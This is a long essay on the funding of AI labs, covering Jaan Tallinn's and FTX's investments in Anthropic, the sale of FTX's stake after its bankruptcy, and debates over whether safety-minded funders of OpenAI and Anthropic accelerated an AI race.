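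Shareholders also lose money when a company causes a scandal or an accident, so owning shares gives investors some financial reason to favor caution. But they can lose no more than the value of their shares, while the harms that worry safety funders would fall on everyone and could be far larger than any company's value. Investors' financial interest therefore leaves out most of the damage to the rest of the world.

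It is also harder to withdraw support from a company than from a grantee. Open Philanthropy paid OpenAI over three years and could then decline to renew, whereas Anthropic received its investors' money at the start. If Tallinn came to think that Anthropic was behaving recklessly, he could sell his shares when the rules allowed it, but Anthropic would keep the money it had already raised. The shares might also go to someone who cared less about safety, which is what he had invested to prevent. Both the displacement argument and the rising share price give an investor a reason to keep his shares even if he is unhappy with the company.

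The strongest financial argument for investing is that the shares pay off when the money would be most useful. An AI company is likely to be worth a great deal if AI advances quickly, which is also when the risks and the need for safety work would be greatest. A donor who owned only ordinary shares or government bonds might then have much the same budget for a far larger problem. Tallinn's $60 million would have paid for less than two years of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at their 2025 level, but as an investment it grew enough to pay for centuries of them.

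However, that money was slow to arrive. Ámbito reported that some shareholders who owned more than 0.5% of Anthropic could not sell all their shares for up to a year after the listing, and that on 24 November the share price fell below the $83 the company had sold them for. Tallinn told Manifold in April 2026 that he expected the most dangerous developments in AI within years rather than decades, though he was very uncertain. Someone with that view should value late money less, because the work it could have funded earlier might have mattered more.

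### Would someone else have invested?

The displacement argument depends on what Anthropic would have done without its safety-minded backers. If a venture capital firm had been ready to buy the same shares at the same price, Tallinn's money changed who owned part of Anthropic but did little to speed up the company's work. If nobody else would have invested, his money let Anthropic start sooner or on a larger scale, and he shares the credit or the blame for what it did next.

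Before he invested in Anthropic, Tallinn asked Amodei to look for competing offers from venture capital funds, Ámbito reported, because he wanted to take another investor's place without adding resources that would accelerate AI development. Few investors ask a founder to do this, so the request is good evidence that Tallinn was sincere. But only a real offer on similar terms would show that his money had displaced another investor's.

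Such offers may not have been plentiful. Newcomer, a publication that covers the venture capital industry, reported that firms passed on Anthropic "for years" because they feared that its unusual structure and its emphasis on safety over commercial products made it a bad investment. This fits Anthropic's own announcements, which list eight investors across its first two rounds, none of them a conventional venture capital firm.

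Newcomer also reported that Anthropic told investors it aimed to keep each venture firm's holding small so that no one investor had outsized control. By the autumn of 2026, no venture firm owned more than 2%. The absence of venture firms from the early announcements could therefore reflect their reluctance, Anthropic's preference or both. A firm might have offered money at a lower price, or in return for more control, and Anthropic might have turned it down because Tallinn and the others asked for less. In that case, the safety funders' money gave Anthropic more independence than it would otherwise have had, and probably helped it move somewhat faster.

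Anthropic would probably have found money without its first backers, because its founders had worked on GPT-3, the large language model that preceded ChatGPT. By April 2023 Google had invested $300 million, more than twice the whole of the first round. But Google's money came later, and a company that has to wait a year or two for money, or accept a smaller sum, trains its first models later. The early backers therefore seem to deserve more credit for Anthropic's independence, and more of the responsibility for adding a competitor, than they would if they had simply replaced other investors.

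Tallinn's leading role in getting Anthropic started is also hard to reconcile with his rule about being a small investor. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) noted that the size of his stake after the first round is not public. His stake is small today, and he told the newspaper's start-up site that later rounds had diluted it considerably. Estimates of Anthropic's value in the first round range from PitchBook's $461 million to Äripäev's $623 million, so each $10 million bought roughly 2% of the company. The lead investor in a round also typically negotiates the terms and reassures other potential investors.

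The independence was also temporary. Google invested in Anthropic within two years of the first round, and the company's stock market listing raised more than $80 billion, according to the Times. The new shareholders had no particular reason to share Tallinn's worries. Early safety-minded backers could keep ordinary investors out only while Anthropic needed little enough money for a few rich people to provide it.

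### What the backers think now

By April 2023 Tallinn thought his strategy had failed. The Future of Life Institute had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided acting on it in public. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading labs, and credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power that developers could use to train them.

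Three years later, Tallinn described having even less influence. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, a powerful model, he said that he had not, at least directly. He explained that as Anthropic and its board had grown, each stakeholder had "less and less voice", and that events moved too fast to follow from outside the San Francisco area. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. He still welcomed the delay as an example of a company resisting the pressure to release everything as quickly as possible.

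In the same interview, Tallinn gave an account of the AI race that counts against his own investment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then pause to make AI safer. Tallinn said this plan stopped working once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, were founded, because no company could slow down without dropping out of the race. He did not connect this to his having led Anthropic's first funding round, and OpenAI had probably ended Hassabis's hopes before Anthropic existed. But Tallinn's worry in 2021 that he was paying for proliferation looks well founded.

 

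Tallinn now puts more of his effort into building public demand for regulation. Moskovitz has also turned to public criticism. On the day of the listing, the Times quoted him as saying that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". Both men have spoken out despite owning shares, which is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about conflicts of interest. They were asking for something that could reduce the value of those shares, although Anthropic's managers were free to ignore both men, and Moskovitz and Tuna had by then given up any personal profit from theirs.

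## FTX's investment in Anthropic

Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic over two rounds. In the second round, Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX invested about $500 million. He also funded the FTX Future Fund, which had launched two months earlier. For about half of 2022, his fortune was the source of both a large new safety funder's money and most of the money Anthropic had raised.

According to Kantrowitz's *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bankman-Fried was one of several effective altruists who backed Anthropic when the company and the movement were close. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Bankman-Fried had seemed a good fit because he expected a great deal from AI and was interested in its safety.

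### What FTX bought

Anthropic announced the $580 million round on 29 April 2022, as SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported. Anthropic listed Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, two of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, among the other investors. The shares were held by Alameda Research Ventures, an arm of Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, rather than by FTX itself. Alameda Research Ventures later became Clifton Bay Investments. After FTX failed, Clifton Bay sold most of the stake under its *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024).

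Federal prosecutors dated the purchase to April 2022 in *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter to the trial judge. Some accounts, including those of the crypto news site Unchained and the American Bankruptcy Institute, date it to 2021, but Anthropic raised only $124 million in that year's round, so the $500 million cannot have been part of it. The 2022 round raised $580 million. On these figures, Bankman-Fried's companies provided about 86% of that round and 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in the two rounds together.

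Reports of the stake's size also differ. Kantrowitz gives 13.56%, while *FTX Seeks to Sell 8% Stake in Anthropic for Sake of 'Shareholders'* (2024) cites a court filing that gives 7.84% as of January 2024. Both can be right, because existing investors own a smaller fraction of a company after it issues new shares to raise money. Anthropic raised a lot of money from Google and Amazon between FTX's 2022 investment and January 2024, and FTX's fraction fell by about two fifths. Some accounts say that Bankman-Fried bought 8% for $500 million, which combines the later fraction with the earlier price. Those figures would value Anthropic at more than $6 billion in 2022, whereas a 13.56% stake implies about $3.7 billion.

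Even at the lower valuation, FTX seems to have paid generously. *Google Invests in AI Company Anthropic Despite Ties to FTX Co-Founder* cites a Financial Times report that Google got 10% of Anthropic for around $300 million in late 2022. This implies a valuation of about $3 billion, less than FTX had accepted a few months before. The deals are not fully comparable, because investors had grown more cautious during the year and Google was also becoming Anthropic's preferred cloud provider. But the difference is relevant to Tallinn's hope of displacing money from investors who don't care about safety. FTX supplied six sevenths of its round at a higher price than Google later paid, so it probably added money that Anthropic would not otherwise have had so soon.

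The shares let FTX gain as much as any other shareholder if Anthropic's value rose, but gave it no vote in electing directors. Amodei told Kantrowitz that he had seen enough red flags to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. These terms do not seem to have been widely known in 2022. When FTX collapsed, people on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic* whether the next owner of the stake would get a board seat.

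### The Future Fund

The Future Fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its team was Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Will MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, some of whom later worked for AI companies. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry, the fund had granted about $100 million by the time it closed. Bankman-Fried's companies invested about five times that amount in Anthropic.

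Only part of that $100 million went to AI safety. *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (Daily Nous, 2022) noted that the fund supported academic projects on AI, some of them in philosophy. The fund also gave $15 million to Longview, which advises other donors. Fortune (2022) reported that Longview's website listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. Two of the five people who ran the fund therefore also advised one of its larger grantees, which was a conflict of interest unrelated to Anthropic.

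The public could infer that the Future Fund and Anthropic had the same backer, because Anthropic named FTX's chief executive as its lead investor in its funding announcement and the fund carried FTX's name. Anthropic did not state in the announcement how much of the $580 million came from him. The Future Fund does not appear to have published any account of how it would handle grants that might affect Anthropic's interests. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had at least listed its staff's personal ties to OpenAI on the page for its OpenAI grant.

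A fund that pays for AI safety research and policy work can affect which companies look responsible and which rules legislators consider. The FTX Future Fund's donor had half a billion dollars invested in one of those companies, Anthropic, which created a conflict of interest. The conflict was brief, because the fund closed little more than six months after Anthropic announced the investment.

All five members of the FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before the first of FTX's bankruptcy filings. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the fund. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that they also expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. In their EA Forum statement, they apologised to grantees and offered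 to answer questions by email in a personal capacity.

FTX's collapse hurt the grantees much more than it hurt Anthropic, which already had its money. Some grantees had hired people or planned research based on promised grants they would no longer receive.

Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate, which collects its remaining assets for creditors, reclaim some payments made in the two years before the filing. Even an innocent recipient may have to repay if the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. Grants fit that description well because they are gifts, and all of the Future Fund's grants fell within the two-year period because the fund had existed for only nine months. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organisations, agreed in late 2023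 to return almost $27 million, the amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Anthropic was in a stronger position because it had given shares in exchange for the money, and the estate could sell them.

### Selling the shares

Customers and other creditors disagreed about who should benefit from the stake. Some customers argued that they should, and a group of them objected to the sale. The estate reached a compromise with the group, ABI reported, and Judge John Dorsey approved the sale procedures in February 2024. An attempt to sell the stake in 2023 had failed, but the delay helped creditors because demand for shares in AI companies rose in the meantime.

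The estate sold the stake in two parts, at about $30 a share each time.

| | March 2024 | May 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 29.5 million | about 15 million | about 44.5 million |
| Proceeds | $884 million | $452 million | $1,336 million |
| Largest buyer | ATIC, $500 million | G Squared, $135 million | |

The first sale covered about two thirds of the stake and had 24 buyers, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, agreed to buy 16,664,167 shares, or nearly 3% of Anthropic. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, bought about $100 million worth. Funds managed by Fidelity bought $44 million worth, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. CoinDesk (2024), citing the court filings,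 also named the Ford Foundation, one of America's largest grantmakers, as a buyer.

The venture capital firm G Squared led the second sale, which crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* described using the estate's filings. BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale* put the combined proceeds of both sales at around $800 million, but the first sale alone raised more than that. *FTX Sells Remaining Anthropic Shares for $450 Million* (Lazurek, 2024) gives a total of $1.3 billion, which agrees with the table.

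Two thirds of the stake sold for $884 million in March, which valued the whole stake at about $1.33 billion, or 2.65 times the $500 million that Bankman-Fried had paid. The two sales together brought in slightly more, 2.67 times the cost, for a gain of about $836 million in roughly two years.

It is much harder to estimate what the stake would be worth now. The shares made up nearly 8% of Anthropic in 2024, and 8% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May 2026 would be about $77 billion. That is too high, because later funding rounds would have reduced FTX's share of the company, but even if they had reduced it by two thirds, the stake would have been worth around $25 billion. At the $83 per share that Anthropic charged when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, 44.5 million shares would come to only $3.7 billion, which is almost certainly far too low. New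 share issues alone can't explain the gap between $3.7 billion and $77 billion, so Anthropic has very probably split its shares, giving holders several new ones for each old one.

The estate could not have held the shares for such a gain without making creditors wait and bear the risk. The sale agreement preserved its right to pursue whatever would "maximize the value of its estate", and until the court approved the sale, a higher bidder could take shares from the lowest bidders. This was proper for a bankrupt company, but it meant the shares went to the highest bidders, regardless of their views on AI safety. Anthropic had, however, reportedly ruled out Saudi investors on national security grounds.

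### Why the profit was no defence

By the time Bankman-Fried's trial began in October 2023, Anthropic was trying to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. Press reports suggested that his stake might help repay FTX's customers. Prosecutors expected his lawyers to bring this up, and on 8 October they asked Judge Lewis Kaplan to exclude any evidence of the Anthropic shares' current value.

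Prosecutors said that Bankman-Fried had paid for the shares with customers' deposits. Their main argument was that if he took the deposits by fraud, the offence was complete when he took them, regardless of what later happened to the investment. For the same reason, a sincere belief that the investment would pay everyone back was no defence. Kaplan had already ruled in June that an intention to repay was legally immaterial.

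The prosecutors also warned that the jury might give too much weight to a speculative number. They pointed out that investors had valued FTX itself at around $18 billion in 2021 and $32 billion in 2022, and that its shares were now worthless. Testing Anthropic's valuation properly would have required a small trial within the trial. Kaplan granted the request, according to CoinGape's *Judge Signs Major Order In Sam Bankman-Fried Lawsuit*. The jury convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding customers and investors of billions of dollars, and he received a 25-year sentence.

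On appeal, Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, had wrongly excluded evidence for Bankman-Fried's belief that FTX had enough to cover customers' withdrawals. A federal appeals court rejected this argument and upheld the conviction in June 2026, calling the government's evidence "robust" (AP, 2026). Judge Parker wrote that customers were "defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried*. The court held that the government did not have to prove he meant them to lose money, according to ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the crypto industry, attributes the outcome partly to *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision on what counts as fraud.

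Bankman-Fried had also asked Kaplan for a new trial, citing what he called new evidence. Kaplan refused. According to White, Kaplan wrote that Bankman-Fried had conceded before the trial that essentially the same facts were irrelevant and speculative.

White acknowledges that the Anthropic shares substantially helped to repay FTX's customers, but this doesn't excuse the purchase. Customers had deposited money with an exchange and had not agreed to invest in an AI start-up. If Anthropic had failed, they would have borne the loss. They benefited from its success only because FTX went bankrupt; if FTX had prospered too, Bankman-Fried's companies would have kept the profit.

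The profit also involved a lot of luck. In November 2022, one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it would be very hard to recover anything close to what FTX had paid for the shares. This view was reasonable at the time, because ChatGPT, which did much to raise the value of AI companies, came out only at the end of that month.

### What the non-voting shares achieved

Critics of close ties between funders and AI companies can take the FTX case as a warning that a company's concern for safety doesn't protect it from taking illicit money. Discussing his break with OpenAI, Amodei told Kantrowitz that a company's leaders must be trustworthy and have sincere motives. Yet less than a year and a half after he left, Anthropic took most of its funding from Bankman-Fried. Amodei had noticed red flags and responded by limiting Bankman-Fried's power, but he still accepted the money. Prosecutors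 did not accuse Anthropic of knowing where it came from, and Amodei said Bankman-Fried's conduct was far worse than he had imagined.

Shared beliefs may have made that easier. A donor who talks about AI risk the way a company's founders do, and who funds research they admire, will seem to need less checking than a stranger from a hedge fund. This is a guess about what happened at Anthropic, but it is consistent with Amodei's description of a good fit with some worrying signs.

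Anthropic's defenders can argue that its precautions worked. Bankman-Fried had no vote or board seat, so neither he nor the administrators who later took over his businesses could direct the company. Google invested despite the connection, and Anthropic kept growing. Buyers of FTX's shares had to accept the same limits, so the protection probably outlasted the bankruptcy, and a state-owned investor from Abu Dhabi should not have gained voting rights with its shares.

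Most of the evidence for this defence comes from Amodei, who gave his account after the fraud was exposed and had an obvious interest in looking prudent. The defence is still plausible, because a founder who completely trusted his largest investor would have had little reason to deny him a vote.

The two readings are compatible, because non-voting shares limit an investor's power over a company, regardless of how he got his money. To address the source of the $500 million, Anthropic would have had to investigate it or turn the money down, and turning it down would have left $80 million from the other investors in the round.

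Even if Bankman-Fried had been the honest safety funder he claimed to be, the same terms would have given him no formal say in how Anthropic used his $500 million. Tallinn, by contrast, invested in AI companies to have influence over them from the inside.

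## The objection from within AI safety: the money sped up a race

Some of the harshest critics of the safety funders who backed OpenAI and Anthropic are also worried about advanced AI. They say that people who feared a race to build dangerous AI helped start one, because safety money and a reputation for safety helped OpenAI and then Anthropic grow, attract talented people and compete at the frontier. These critics add that nobody has been held accountable for the decisions that led to this.

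### Early and later versions of the charge

The objection is older than the 2017 grant. OpenAI's founders planned to share its work widely so that no one could monopolise AI. Within days of the launch in December 2015, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticised the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* He granted that sharing made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but feared that otherwise the most careless person in the world would always move first.

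Ben Hoffman made a fuller case in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* in April 2017, soon after the grant. He had once shared a house with Paul Christiano, the OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, so he was criticising people from his own circle. He considered two possibilities.

Suppose first that OpenAI's research leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work. Once it has a close competitor, each team worries that the other will finish first with something unsafe, so each skips some precautions. Seeing the other hurry gives each team another reason to hurry. Publishing the results helps more labs join the race.

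If the research is a dead end, OpenAI does harm by absorbing money, recruits and attention that could have gone to groups working directly on alignment. Hoffman pointed out that it would also take up a good deal of Karnofsky's time.

Hoffman thought the second possibility was more likely, but the first is the one that matters now, because OpenAI went on to build the kind of systems that safety funders worry about most.

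Remmelt Ellen, who has helped to run a training programme called AI Safety Camp, looked beyond one grant. In *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), he asked Effective Altruism Forum readers what would have happened without the OpenAI grant, the investments in Anthropic, and Tallinn's and Musk's early money for DeepMind. He also listed indirect help, including his own programme, 80,000 Hours' job recommendations and a MIRI conference where DeepMind's founders pitched to Peter Thiel, who became their biggest investor.

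In 2024 Stephen Fowler, a LessWrong contributor who said he knew nothing of Open Philanthropy's internal workings, argued that OpenAI was neglecting safety and that this had been the likely outcome from the start, because people rarely turn down enormous profits and power. He concluded that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in AI safety decisions again. He also wanted objective outsiders to re-examine those people's other major decisions, and he named Karnofsky and Christiano.

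The charge holds only if the funders made the companies stronger, through their money, their endorsement or the people they attracted, and the stronger companies made the whole field move faster. A funder whose money did not strengthen a company could still have strengthened it by helping it recruit.

### What $30 million changed at OpenAI

Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, gives a rough picture of the early money. Musk put in $38 million in the first years, and Altman testified that he had donated more than $20 million in cash, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million makes about $88 million, of which the grant is 34%. The true share must be lower, because OpenAI had other donors. (A Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI spoke of $60 million growing into $200 billion, but $60 million is too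 little to cover even these three donors.)

The grant was also large relative to OpenAI's running costs. According to Fowler, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, which was a quarter of its expenses. That implies a budget of about $32 million, so Open Philanthropy paid for almost a third of it each year. Over three years, the grant added up to roughly one year's costs at the 2017 rate. If nobody had replaced the money, OpenAI might have lost up to a year of work at that scale.

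Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, thinks OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. He replied under his own name in an Effective Altruism Forum thread about how Open Philanthropy had used its board seat. After rereading some messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm before 2019. The other early funders might also have given more.

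The first part of this reply is correct, since OpenAI had existed for more than a year when it got the grant, but it doesn't answer the better critics. Another participant in the thread asked whether OpenAI, with $30 million less, would have impressed Microsoft before running out of money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

The participant compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of producing a spectacular result. The chance of at least one success after *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. An extra $30 million raises a lab's chance of success from 45% to 60% if it already has $60 million, but adds less than a fifth of a percentage point if it already has $500 million. The 1% is invented, but the model shows why the disagreement depends so heavily on how much other money OpenAI could have raised.

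Moskovitz thought there was plenty. He replied that OpenAI didn't need to go straight to $1 billion, because another $30 million at any valuation would have kept it going until it had something better to show. Its founding donors had also pledged up to $1 billion. Moskovitz had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, and had watched its investors put in money because they liked the story and saw some modest progress.

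The events of 2019 partly support him. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI's first for-profit backers included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and a foundation belonging to LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and that Microsoft was not part of that initial round. Microsoft also does not seem to have waited for one spectacular result. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that he had seen a robot at OpenAI that could solve a Rubik's cube, but nothing that fitted Microsoft's commercial interests. Microsoft wanted insight into AI because Google seemed to be pulling ahead.

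The pledges are weaker evidence. Musk, the best-known founding donor, gave $38 million of the promised $1 billion. OpenAI's lawyers say he wanted control of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017. By February 2018 he was telling the staff that he was leaving. If OpenAI had had less money, it could not have counted on him to make up the shortfall, except perhaps on his own terms.

If Moskovitz is right that the grant delayed OpenAI's turn to investors, it may have slowed the company's commercial growth. But it also paid for more research that OpenAI could later show those investors. Moskovitz hoped that the grant had slowed things down and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up. His judgement deserves some weight because he had seen the correspondence, though it also warrants some suspicion because the money was his. The grant most likely sped things up or slowed them down by some months, and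 outsiders can't determine which.

The charge is harder to dismiss for Anthropic, which got most of its early money from investors who said they cared about safety. Tallinn has since replied to critics on LessWrong that Anthropic's founders could easily have raised a similar sum from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation, but didn't want those investors' profit motive to shape their strategy. His account is hard to reconcile with Newcomer's report that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years, and nobody has pointed to a rival offer as large as FTX's $500 million.

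### The people who followed the money

Some defenders of the grant think the people who worked at OpenAI sped up AI far more than the money did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told Remmelt that the OpenAI grant was "quite likely the best grant that OpenPhil has made" in terms of its positive effect. He thought the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence. But he guessed that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had sped up the arrival of advanced AI by six months to three years.

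Greenblatt added that other people he had talked to thought the speed-up was smaller, and that the grant was not the reason most of these employees worked at OpenAI. He thought the grant's main danger was that it implicitly endorsed OpenAI as an employer. He still guessed that the employees' presence had been good on balance, because of their safety work and the influence they gained.

Nick Laing, another forum user, thought that even a 0.001% contribution to the race might outweigh the benefits. Greenblatt replied that he would gladly accept a race 0.001% faster if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although he expected the real speed-up to be much larger. Laing liked the argument but said, very tentatively, that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up might outweigh the benefit of a 5% gain in focus.

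If advanced AI were ten years away, 0.001% of that time would be less than an hour and 0.1% would be under four days. If the grant accounted for 1% of the speed-up that Greenblatt attributed to staff, it would have brought advanced AI forward by about two to eleven days. So anyone who accepts his estimate and shares Laing's instinct has reason to worry about even a small effect on recruitment.

There is little evidence that the grant drew researchers to OpenAI. The researchers who mattered most were already there. Dario Amodei went on to lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Christiano helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, which later made chatbots useful to ordinary customers. For those who joined later, Fowler relied on his impressions from conferences and job boards. A commenter on Hoffman's other post about the grant said in 2017 that she had not met anyone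 who took Open Philanthropy's involvement as proof that OpenAI was serious about safety. Neither can settle the matter, and nobody seems to have asked a large sample of OpenAI's staff why they joined.

Anthropic's reputation for safety probably did more to attract people. Samin, an AI safety campaigner, claims in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that dozens of employees make Anthropic's models more capable because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the frontier, though they would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He accepts that people might reasonably do alignment research at Anthropic, but he objects to safety-minded people doing the work that drives the race.

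One reply on LessWrong was that if everyone worried about AI avoided such jobs, the jobs would mostly go to people who don't care about the danger, and progress would slow only slightly. This is a good argument if the companies can easily find equally skilled researchers with different values, but it is much weaker for exceptional researchers. If a company could not have replaced Amodei in 2018, it would have moved more slowly without him. Defenders who claim that safety-minded staff were important but sped nothing up have to say that the company could have replaced their skill but not their caution.

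### Would there have been a race anyway?

In 2017, readers told Hoffman that he was wrong to describe a contest between only two labs. Google Brain and Facebook's AI lab were already large research groups, and one reader thought Microsoft and Baidu probably belonged on the list. Another reader, Andrew Schreiber, argued that DeepMind had done far more to start an arms race than OpenAI had. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game with deep roots in Korea, Japan and China, and Schreiber expected governments there to respond. Hoffman conceded that he might have overestimated DeepMind's lead.

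These readers were right that many organisations could do AI research, but they underestimated how much one company could influence the others. In a 2025 LessWrong essay, Remmelt Ellen argued that no other company had been prepared to train language models on text at OpenAI's scale. By his account, Google's head of AI research failed to persuade the company's executives to invest heavily even after GPT-3, and they changed course only after ChatGPT came out. He guessed that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Someone would probably have built one eventually, since Google had invented the underlying design, but ChatGPT clearly intensified the competition.

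Alexander's worry about openness has proved less justified. OpenAI stopped publishing its most important work, and its lawyer said in closing arguments in 2026 that the company had dropped its open-source aim to avoid speeding up competitors. OpenAI drew others into the race mainly by showing them what was possible and how much money they could make from it.

If OpenAI did start a race, Musk bears more responsibility than Open Philanthropy. He helped found OpenAI and gave it more money than Open Philanthropy did. By Hoffman's account, he helped found it because the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had persuaded him that AI was dangerous. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee, testified that when Musk left in 2018, he seemed to want to build general AI very fast because he feared what someone else might do with it. Achiam told him in front of the staff that this was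 unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. The charge that fear of AI helped start the race is therefore stronger than the charge against Open Philanthropy's grant.

Anthropic joined a race that had already begun. A LessWrong writer has reported that Moskovitz believed Anthropic had a policy against advancing the frontier of AI. The writer asked several employees about this, and some said that not advancing the frontier had been a priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. If the report is accurate, one of Anthropic's first backers misunderstood what the company had promised on the issue that mattered most to critics of the investment.

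Karnofsky argued in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the AI race is not a coordination problem, because too many developers genuinely want to race. This is a fair description of 2025, when several giant companies were competing, but a weaker defence of decisions made in 2017 and 2021, when there were fewer contenders and the two companies the safety funders backed were not yet leaders.

### Who should answer for it

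Fowler's demand for consequences provoked a long argument on LessWrong. Several people objected that he was judging the grant by how things had turned out. They said that if leaders lose their positions whenever a risky decision fails, they will stop taking worthwhile risks, while nobody will punish them for missed opportunities. One proposed an investigation without blame, like those airlines and hospitals use, because people who expect punishment hide what they know.

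Others thought the comparison was misleading. An airline can investigate its staff because they answer to it, but it was unclear who Karnofsky or Christiano answered to. One participant, who said he had publicly opposed the strategy of working inside AI companies since 2018, argued that the strategy had failed in predictable ways and that many of those involved should leave.

One commenter suggested that the best sign of a foreseeable mistake would be that people had objected at the time. Hoffman objected publicly within weeks and wrote that he could not find anyone worried about long-term AI risk who would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. His objection rules out the excuse that nobody could have known, but it does not show that Open Philanthropy acted carelessly. Open Philanthropy hoped to change that plan, and much of Hoffman's case rested on a two-lab race that his readers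 disputed.

Permanent exclusion is a severe penalty for a decision whose effects are still so uncertain. Fowler's better point is that the grant should be reviewed. He estimated that $30 million could have funded an organisation the size of MIRI for about a decade at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget, so the grant had a considerable opportunity cost even if it did no harm. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its own reviews of the grant. In the forum thread, Moskovitz said he wasn't sure what he could share for legal reasons, and that it is hard to tell what difference any one director makes.

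Confidentiality also protects the companies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has written about lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements at Anthropic, in a note listed in Gwern's *‘Anthropic’ directory*. Non-disparagement agreements bar signers from criticising the company. Another critic reported that Anthropic had put such terms into severance agreements and backed away from them after an outcry over similar ones at OpenAI. These agreements matter to donors because former employees are among the few people who could tell them whether their money had done what they hoped.

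The courts have not answered the question either. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the critics mainly targeted Anthropic. In his essay that year, Remmelt Ellen called its founders moderate accelerationists whose work had shortened the time available so much that no safety research could make up for it. An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims were wrong and that he would have quit and spoken out years earlier if he had agreed with it. He said he relied partly on non-public information, which readers could not check.

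Tallinn engaged with the criticism more fully, accepting that investing could signal approval. He said he had discussed this with Yudkowsky before putting money into Anthropic. He also accepted that investors known for caring about safety might have helped the company recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. But he wasn't convinced that the world would have been better if he had declined. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, had turned down the chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and partly because he thought owning shares would bias him.

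Critics had a new complaint in 2026, when Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped what many of them had understood as a promise to pause development if the risks grew too great. Tallinn and Moskovitz also wanted the race to slow down, so by then some of the dispute was about how to describe a disappointment that both sides shared. Neither man has said that he should not have invested.

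## The objection from politics and industry: the charities serve one company

Critics within AI safety blame the funders for helping Anthropic enter the AI race, while politicians, investors and rival companies accuse them of helping it win by paying charities to promote rules that would hold back its competitors. People usually call this regulatory capture. In the narrow sense, the term means that a government agency has come to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier. In arguments about AI, people also use the term for an earlier stage, when a company seeks new rules because they will burden its rivals more than itself.

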